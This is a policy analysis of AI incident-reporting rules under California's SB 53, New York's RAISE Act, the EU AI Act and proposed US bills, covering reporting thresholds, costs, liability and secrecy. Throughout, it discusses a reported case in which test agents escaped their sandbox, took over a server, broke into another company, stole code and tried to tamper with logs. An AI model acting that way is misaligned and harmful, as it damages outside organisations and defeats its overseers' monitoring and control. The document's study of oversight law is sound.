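Only the deception clause covers an event that has done no harm. It is also the hardest to apply, because a developer has to judge whether its model's behaviour made a disaster "materially" more likely.

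Developers must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the report to include the date of discovery, although the deadline depends on it. Cal OES could ask for that date on its form.

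Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That list does not include other developers or likely victims, though their counterparts most needed a warning before the crash of Flight 514 and the accident at Three Mile Island. The law gives Cal OES no new power to inspect a developer's logs.

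Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a report on dangerous capabilities before release. But it applies only if the developer has made an assessment, and a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the danger it describes.

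Employees get some protection if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while fixing a server might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and might not help if nobody had broken a law.

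The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under this law if they don't.

No one routinely checks whether developers comply with SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state is therefore most likely to catch a developer that fails to report an incident when the public already knows about it.

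### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely adopts California's definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has a similar framework, SB 315, which Singer and colleagues say was inspired by California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sees signs of a consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, based on these three states' measures and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But states could still disagree about which incidents developers must report.

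The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". By default, the systemic-risk category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

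The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Developers must send a first report within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code's definition of a cybersecurity breach includes the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt. In California, the same theft would count only after it had led to an injury, and the thief might have been using the model for months by then.

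American companies also have general reporting duties that predate these laws. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. But CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, reviewed these duties in September 2026 and found no broad federal duty for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

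| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses covered | Investigation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Cal OES; another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Only some deception of the developer | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California | No |
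| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Only as background to a serious incident | The developer's own analysis of the cause |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Four business days from deciding it is material | The public | No | No |
| US state data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | No | Varies by state |

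The securities and data-breach rules put the duty to report mainly on the company whose systems or data were compromised. That works if the company notices, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had noticed nothing, so they could not have reported anything. AI laws help here because they put a duty on the developer, which may be the only party that knows about the incident.

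### The Hugging Face incident under each law

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, broke into another company and stole private code. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold.

The wording of the law suggests why. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but the clause on loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The agents had also carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two behaviours that the law associates with catastrophic risk, but the break-in fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

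It is less clear whether the deception clause applied. According to the outside investigators, agents tried to tamper with logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. The exception for tests might not have applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make agents deceive it. But the clause would also have required the deception to have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An official could reasonably have argued either way, and a company's lawyers would probably argue that the risk had not materially increased.

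In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The difference probably comes from the words "serious cybersecurity breach" in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The Code expressly includes cyberattacks, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no minimum number of casualties or billion-dollar threshold. A company whose agents spent three days inside another company's systems would find it hard to argue that the breach was not serious.

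The notice doesn't prove that EU law required one. OpenAI may have given it out of caution or because it wanted good relations with a regulator. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August.

The securities rules didn't help either, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private companies.

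Adding cyberattacks to California's list would not by itself ensure earlier warning. If SB 53 had covered the break-in, a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

A report would have been much more useful on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a package server, or on 5 July, when they learned that someone had taken it over. Even if California's law had covered these events, its 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 12 July to report the misuse (the second day of the attack) and until 20 July to report the takeover (a week after the attack ended). A five-day deadline, like the Code's for cybersecurity breaches, would have required reports by 2 July and 10 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's law would have given warning only if it had covered more kinds of events and set a shorter deadline.

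The EU's rules might not have produced that warning either. The takeover of OpenAI's own server had not yet seriously harmed anyone outside the company, and the Code covers near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident.

### What officials have received so far

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page through which developers submit their reports, gives no figures on how many have arrived or what officials did with them. The law requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report, starting on 1 January 2027, with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must start publishing a similar report about whistleblowers on the same date.

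The first report may contain few incidents or none. An empty report would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers didn't notice the incidents that did happen, or that they noticed them and decided they didn't meet the threshold. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers will often decide the threshold hasn't been met. Cal OES could make the report more informative by also stating how many summaries of internal risk it received and whether it asked any developer for more information.

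The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, scored 24 countries on their readiness to deal with frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only six countries reached the top two of five tiers for reporting incidents and near misses, compared with 16 for monitoring risks. Many governments apparently monitor risks but lack a reliable way for people to report them.

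To reach the second tier on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling a specific incident. The last condition is useful because it separates a working system from a law that nobody uses, though it may be unfair to a country that handles reports well but confidentially.

The score is less informative about near misses than its name suggests. A country can reach the second tier without covering them, and can reach the top tier without them if it also has formal arrangements for sharing information and has responded to an incident in a public database. The study therefore doesn't show that six countries require reports of near misses, and the true number may well be lower.

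Other surveys confirm that the duties are patchy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the 20 had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Canada was one of the eight, although it already has a body that evaluates AI models. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that most AI in use around the world falls outside any incident reporting framework. The surveys may differ partly because the 20-jurisdiction study also counted duties on online platforms, public bodies and companies that use AI.

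None of the 20 jurisdictions requires anyone to combine reports from different developers. If models from three companies failed in the same way, each company could comply fully and no official would have a duty to notice the pattern. A pattern could also be missed if the reports were split among California, New York and Brussels, which will each receive their own. Cal OES is allowed, but not required, to send its reports to the federal government.

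### OpenAI's request to widen the law

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout a model's development. It used the term "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

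Constantin describes this as a reversal by a company that had fought the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, but California did not consider SB 53 until 2025, so Engadget may have been thinking of SB 1047. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* gives a more careful account. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom, asking California to align its rules with federal and international ones and warning against fragmented regulation. The letter did not mention SB 53. Diario TI calls the new position a change of emphasis, which may be too kind, since OpenAI had wanted California to defer to other governments and was now asking it to go further than it already had.

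OpenAI's definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face and probably the three that Anthropic disclosed in July. It doesn't require an injury, and the word "could" allows it to include near misses. But it is limited to other organisations' confidential information, so it would probably not have covered agents taking over OpenAI's own server. It would also exclude the invented murder tip and the visa applications. The published request is for monitoring, which would deal with the longest delays in the 2026 cases, but the state would learn nothing unless the law also required developers to report what they found.

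OpenAI's emphasis on training and evaluation is also slightly misleading. SB 53's definition of an incident doesn't exclude models that are still inside the company, and the reporting form must include a question about internal use. The Hugging Face incident fell outside the law more because of the injury requirement than because of the model's stage of development. Stating explicitly that tests count would still be worthwhile, because a developer might otherwise argue that they don't.

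### What GovAI and Carnegie recommend

Kara's brief for GovAI makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU. The two that would do the most for early warning would extend the duty to report, one to near misses and the other to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's server would probably qualify under both.

Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Neither California nor the EU requires such investigations. Two related recommendations would help any investigator by requiring developers to preserve specified data and by providing more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. Without better identification, government agencies may not know which company to call about suspicious activity on their websites.

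The sixth recommendation is to pilot safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records requests, but it doesn't stop prosecutors or plaintiffs from using them as evidence. Its only good-faith protection covers statements that turn out to be false or misleading. Starting with a pilot seems right because nobody yet knows how much protection would change developers' behaviour.

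The final recommendation is for developers to plan how they will fix failures, for someone to check that they have done so, and for the lessons to reach the rest of the industry. This may be what existing laws neglect most. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the more general point that collecting information about incidents doesn't reduce risk by itself. It also lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an unsolved research problem, so not everyone shares Kara's confidence about near misses.

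Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report, published in November, focuses more on making the present law work. It identifies three early choices that will shape California's system for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials triage information about incidents. It also says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of its authors has since joined Cal OES, so some of this advice may reach the people who handle the reports. Two other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a direct interest in the outcome.

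California can follow both sets of advice if it does so in the right order. As the earlier example of 2,000 reports showed, an office that can't sort the reports it receives may learn less if the threshold is lowered. Cal OES could build its triage now, while it probably receives few reports, and be ready when the Legislature widens the law.

### The case for a narrow threshold

A narrow threshold gives companies legal certainty, which matters when the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Companies know what a death or an injury is, but lawyers could dispute whether an agent's behaviour was "significant" or an event was nearly serious. California's law provides less certainty than it appears to, because its only clause on harmless events is also its vaguest. A short list of specific events, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission, would be about as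 clear as the injury rule and much more useful as a warning.

A narrow threshold also keeps out trivial reports. This matters, because American banks filed many of them when they faced a vague duty backed by heavy fines. But so far California seems more at risk of getting too few reports than too many. The best-known control incident of the year fell outside its law. So few companies train frontier models that requiring them to report a list of specific events would probably produce dozens of reports a year at most, if they filed one report for each underlying fault.

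The political argument was the strongest when the law passed. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording might have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom vetoed the bill after eight members of Congress from California intervened in the debate. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 called it "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the tech industry weakened it further. A bill with a broad duty to report near misses might also have been vetoed, which would have left California with no reporting system.

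California also had a reasonable case for starting with a modest law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as building evidence through transparency before regulating more heavily. Cal OES had never run a system like this, and starting small gave it time to learn.

These arguments are better reasons for accepting the compromise in 2025 than for keeping it now. SB 1047 contained much more than incident reporting, and in his veto message Newsom objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, so the veto is little evidence of whether he would have rejected a broader reporting duty alone. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed the original bill. Other developers would find it harder to claim that any expansion would be unworkable now that OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. A threshold this high also produces very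 little of the evidence that was supposed to inform the next law.

California could widen its reporting duty without amending the law if the federal government set stricter standards first. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. Stricter standards would bind only the developers that chose them, but a developer that did so and then failed to meet them would break California law, even if the federal document was voluntary.

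Otherwise, the Legislature has to make the change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't cover "critical safety incident", the definition that excluded the Hugging Face attack from the law's scope.

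## What reporting costs developers in compliance, liability and secrets

If California widened its definition of an incident, developers would have to report more often, and the burden of reporting would matter more. Filling in the form is probably the smallest part of that burden.

### The cost of filing

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed quarterly reports on the largest AI models would take companies about 5,000 hours a year in total. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. If all 15 reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which would cost about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A company can't plan for an incident report the way it can for a quarterly one, and has to write it in a hurry, often before it understands what happened.

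CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents, gives a better idea of what unplanned reports cost. When CISA proposed rules under it in April 2024, it estimated that they would cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports by 2033. It put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government, or about $12,350 per report combined. This overstates the cost of writing a report, because the industry figure includes the time all the organisations would spend reading the rule, and at least a third of them would never file a report.

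In the earlier illustrative example, one report in 100 gave a warning worth $10 million, so reporting paid for itself if each report cost less than $100,000. Reports that cost as much as those under CIRCIA would be well below that limit.

These estimates could change because the rule is not final. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027. It would apply to companies in 16 sectors, including finance, energy and information technology, but exempt most small businesses.

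Industry's complaint about duplication is stronger. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. CIRCIA excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already told another federal agency that has agreed to share the information. AI developers have no such arrangement. From January 2027, a developer whose model caused a sufficiently serious cyberattack could have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to the EU within five days and to California within 15 days.

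A common form would remove much of this work, but the authorities receiving it may need different information. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should harmonise cyber reporting by tying each requirement to a public purpose. Officials need a few facts quickly for an early warning, but to draw lessons for the industry they need the cause, which may take weeks to find. A developer could meet both needs by sending every authority the same short notice, followed by a single report for the authorities to share.

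A December 2025 executive order from the Trump administration told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order To Promote National AI Policy Framework*. A single standard would save developers money, but if it required less than California does, officials would lose some of the limited information they are now entitled to.

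### The cost of monitoring and investigation

Developers spend far more on finding an incident and working out what happened. In their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root cause. As Hoefer describes the guidance, developers should then write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before the system runs again.

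In Anthropic's search for break-ins, software picked out 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. If a person had needed five minutes for each, the review would have taken about 767,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 400 people. If Claude's review cost five cents per transcript, the total would have been $460,000. Both rates are guesses, but they suggest that monitoring on this scale is affordable only because a model can do the reading. A developer may also have to suspend its tests during an investigation, and only the developer can estimate the value of the lost research.

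Critics are therefore right that an effective reporting law costs developers much more than the paperwork. But a developer that runs hacking tests ought to monitor them anyway, to avoid breaking into strangers' systems. The cost of monitoring should count against the law only where the developer would not otherwise have done it. That added cost will be highest for careless developers, whose monitoring most needs to improve.

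A start-up might struggle to pay for any of this, but the first laws mostly leave start-ups out. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

at a cost of about $139 million. A company that can spend that much on training a model can afford someone to write incident reports. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so a model costing about $14 million would reach it. Both figures will fall as chips improve, which is a good reason to review the thresholds regularly.

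Small companies would have more to fear from Matias and Zhang's proposal to extend the reporting duty to everyone between the developer and the user. Lawmakers could exempt small businesses, as CISA plans to do under CIRCIA, but a small company that gave a powerful agent too much freedom would then not have to report.

### How a candid report becomes evidence

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is much easier if staff knew about the problem beforehand. In a candid incident report, the developer might write that an engineer saw the agent probing outside systems on Monday and let the test run until Thursday. American courts generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, so the hospital could show that sentence to a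 jury.

The developer's lawyers can't easily predict which admissions will matter. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes, or how careful developers have to be. The user's instructions may also be partly to blame. A cautious lawyer will therefore want to cut anything from an incident report that might look like an admission.

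Companies that suffer data breaches already behave this way. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers who wanted to keep an investigation out of court often told the investigators not to recommend improvements, and limited who inside the company could see the findings. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but they are good evidence that fear of a lawsuit can stop a company's own engineers, as well as the government, from learning what went wrong.

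This is a problem for the Trump administration, which wants to rely on lawsuits but also wants developers to be candid about risks. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. The White House's Super Intelligence Force agreed at its first meeting to set up ways for developers to give the government early warnings. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force also planned a law enforcement committee that would include the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A developer that warned the task force might therefore be giving evidence to the people who would take it to court. The FAA avoided this problem in the 1970s by having NASA collect pilots' reports.

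### Ways to protect a report

CIRCIA contains protections that lawmakers could copy for AI incident reports. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a report, and courts can't admit the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. Regulators generally can't take enforcement action based on information they obtained only from the report. As with the NTSB's accident reports, plaintiffs can still use the company's other records.

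Confidentiality only partly protects a developer. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and rivals, but a court could still order the developer to produce its own copy.

A safe harbour could go furthest, by reducing or removing the penalty for the incident itself. It would need an exception for recklessness, because otherwise a developer could knowingly run a dangerous test and escape punishment by reporting the result. But the exception would make the protection less certain. If a developer's staff had let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's did in June, the developer could not be sure before reporting whether a court would call that reckless. Lawmakers could offer something narrower and more certain, such as no fine for mistakes in a first report that the developer corrects within 30 days.

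| Protection | What the developer gains | What a victim can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use in court | Plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence | Sue, using logs, emails and testimony | The developer may claim that other documents were part of preparing the report |
| Confidentiality | Rivals and the public can't read the report | Sue, and ask the court for the report | Victims may never learn that they have a claim |
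| Safe harbour with an exception for recklessness | Smaller penalties, or none | Sue, unless the law also blocks private lawsuits | Nobody can be sure in advance what counts as reckless |

The main objection to all of these is that they protect developers to the detriment of the people their models harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, made a similar argument about a Senate telecommunications security bill that would limit the liability of large technology firms. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called the bill "a dangerous proposal that could make a bad problem a whole lot worse".

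Limiting the report's use in court answers most of this objection, because the victim can still sue and win. But victims first have to know they have been harmed. If Anthropic had reported its models' break-ins only to a government agency, and the agency had kept the report secret, the organisations that had noticed nothing might never have found out. The law could therefore protect a report only if the developer promptly told the victims and preserved its logs for them. Some developers would find these conditions too demanding, but those that accepted them would be no worse off in court than if they had written no report.

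### Whom the White House's November recommendation protects

The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November 2026 and recommended that government agencies treat companies more leniently after cyber incidents. Accounts differ on which companies it meant. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed official, that the task force wanted to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. If that is right, the task force had changed direction, because a month earlier it had threatened developers with consequences.

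The task force's own statement suggests that liability relief is meant for companies that AI systems attack. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, dates the statement to 13 November and describes the beneficiaries as organisations that fall victim to AI-powered cyberattacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes its reference to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That description fits a bank whose defences have become outdated better than it fits the developer of the agent that broke in.

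CNA also reported that the meeting treated the two groups separately. The task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The members also discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure to reveal attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The recommendation is therefore best read as legal relief for victims of attacks. It would help a company like Hugging Face after a break-in like July's, but OpenAI could not count on it, and the October warning to developers still applies. An AI developer would presumably benefit if somebody else's agent attacked it.

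The relief is also limited for the companies it does cover. It would last at least 12 months, and it only encourages agencies to hold back. The FTC can normally treat poor security as an unfair or deceptive practice, and many states have their own security requirements, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. A federal recommendation doesn't stop a state from enforcing its own law or a customer from suing.

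The task force argued that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting. Uren agrees that it would be perverse to punish a company for security that was adequate a year ago. But he would like the government to do more to help companies adapt, for example by giving them more freedom to experiment with AI defences. Leniency without a time limit would reward companies that never improved, so the 12-month term seems sensible, provided the task force doesn't keep renewing it.

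### The law that protects companies sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies exchange technical signs of a cyberattack with each other and the government, and gives them some protection from lawsuits for doing so. According to CNA, the act also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

The Act lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. That October, CSC 2.0 (2025), which continues the work of a congressional cybersecurity commission, wrote that weaker liability protections had strained trust between companies and the government. Since the lapse, Congress has relied on temporary extensions, and the current one expires on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want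 Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

Renewing the Act would help AI incident reporting only a little. If a developer's agent exploited a software flaw, the developer could probably share the technical details under the Act. The Act probably wouldn't cover a report that a model gives useful advice on nerve agents, or that AI agents in a test have started leaving each other messages. It also protects a company only for sharing the information, so a developer could still be liable for the break-in itself.

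### What a report could give away

A developer explaining why its agents escaped may have to describe how it trains and confines them, which its rivals would like to know. The report may also describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. A list of the new flaws that OpenAI's Astra found in tests would be useful to criminals until the software's makers fixed them. The government is already collecting such lists through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House (2026) announced in July. A file on dangerous capabilities could do harm for longer. A foreign intelligence service could use it to decide which model's weights to steal.

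The government can't promise to keep these files safe. In January 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, the kind of files that critics of AI reporting worry about. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data. In October 2026 a group of hackers claimed to have obtained records from the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Nextgov reported that the leak exposed staff members' contact details and sensitive information about their jobs.

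Developers can reduce the danger by sending less detail. In June, OpenAI could have warned officials in one sentence that agents in its hacking tests were using a package server to reach the internet. Other developers could have checked their own servers without learning anything about how OpenAI trains its models. Officials can start preparing for a model that helps with biological weapons before they know which questions it answers. The most sensitive details could stay on the developer's premises, where officials with security clearances could read them. This would slow an investigation somewhat, but it need not delay the first warning.

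Secrecy also has drawbacks for the public. The task force held its November meeting in private, and Bloomberg had to rely on an anonymous official, which may be why readers got two versions of whom the recommendation protected. Voters and journalists would find it even harder to judge whether officials had handled a confidential incident report well.

Officials could deal with part of this by delaying publication. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A government could likewise wait until the developer had fixed the cause of a serious AI incident, then publish what happened without instructions that would help an attacker. Delay wouldn't work for a dangerous capability that the developer can't remove, and officials might have to keep some of those reports secret for years.

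### Whether reporting favours large firms or slows innovation

Even a modest fixed cost can be a burden for a small company. If monitoring and reporting cost $500,000 a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but 10% for one that brings in $5 million. Large developers might welcome a reporting law because it would keep out competitors.

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that regulation can have this effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. But the GDPR applies to very small companies and restricts what they can do with people's data, whereas an incident reporting law mainly requires a company to tell officials what has happened. The study is a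 reason for caution about requiring reports from every business that builds an agent, but it is much weaker evidence about the few companies that can afford to train frontier models.

The December 2025 executive order also claimed that differing state laws were especially hard on start-ups. According to *White House Executive Order* (Payne, 2025), the order objected that some states require companies to build ideological bias into their models and regulate beyond their own borders, but these two objections have little to do with incident reports.

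California's experience is so far only weak evidence about how SB 53 affects innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models in 2026 while the law was in force, but nobody knows whether they would have moved faster without it. OpenAI probably would not have asked for a stronger law if it expected long delays, although it can bear the cost more easily than a smaller rival.

Officials' response to a report could slow a developer down far more than writing the report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for two weeks after officials learned of a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. That interruption probably cost Anthropic and its customers more than years of paperwork would have. A developer that remembers this may hesitate to report the next weakness, even if no court could use the report against it. Officials could lessen that fear by publishing in advance what evidence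 they would need before restricting a model.

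## What governments, developers and the public now ask for

By December 2026, parts of the US government had taken different positions on whether developers must report AI incidents. Two bills in the House of Representatives would require reports. A White House task force had demanded them without naming a law, and three federal agencies had asked for voluntary reports. Statements like these are good evidence of what people want, or at least what they want to be seen supporting. They can't show that reporting works, since a politician can support a reporting law without knowing how many incidents it would catch.

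### Two bills in the House

On 25 June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. He supports it with the early-warning argument. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, as AI systems become more able to evade human oversight, the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

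A House bill would give developers seven days after discovering a dangerous capability, a security breach or a safety incident to report it to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents. It would also decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds, after consulting developers and other experts. Leaving these decisions to Commerce is reasonable because officials can update a threshold faster than Congress can amend a law. But until Commerce makes them, nobody can say whether the bill would have covered the agents that left each other notes on OpenAI's server.

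It is also hard to say when a developer "discovers" a capability. For OpenAI's Astra, the date could be 6 August, when the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for hacking, or 1 September, when it confirmed that level. A report would have been due by 13 August counting from the first date, or by 8 September counting from the second. OpenAI told the public before either deadline, so a rule like this would matter most for a developer that preferred to keep quiet.

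Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill starts from California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any loss of control. A developer would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if lives were at imminent risk. An earlier draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

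The 72 hours would start when a developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a developer could miss the deadline by failing to draw that conclusion from facts it already had. This would have mattered at OpenAI, where staff saw what agents were doing weeks before the company's leaders understood it. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and in June OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the agents because it could stop their test. That argument would have been harder to make on 5 July, when OpenAI learned that someone had taken over its server. If the 72 hours had started that day, a report would have been due three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

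Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would also require outside checks on developers. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can see records and question staff, so an audit might well uncover an incident that the developer never reported. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge at least twice a year whether their protections are adequate. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. Developers would choose and pay these firms, which creates an obvious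 conflict of interest. The bill forbids tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

After the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, developers may care most about the section on emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These requirements would improve on June's unpublished order, but they wouldn't necessarily shorten the interruption, because even a provisional order could last 45 days. The limits apply only to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could avoid them by giving a different reason for a restriction.

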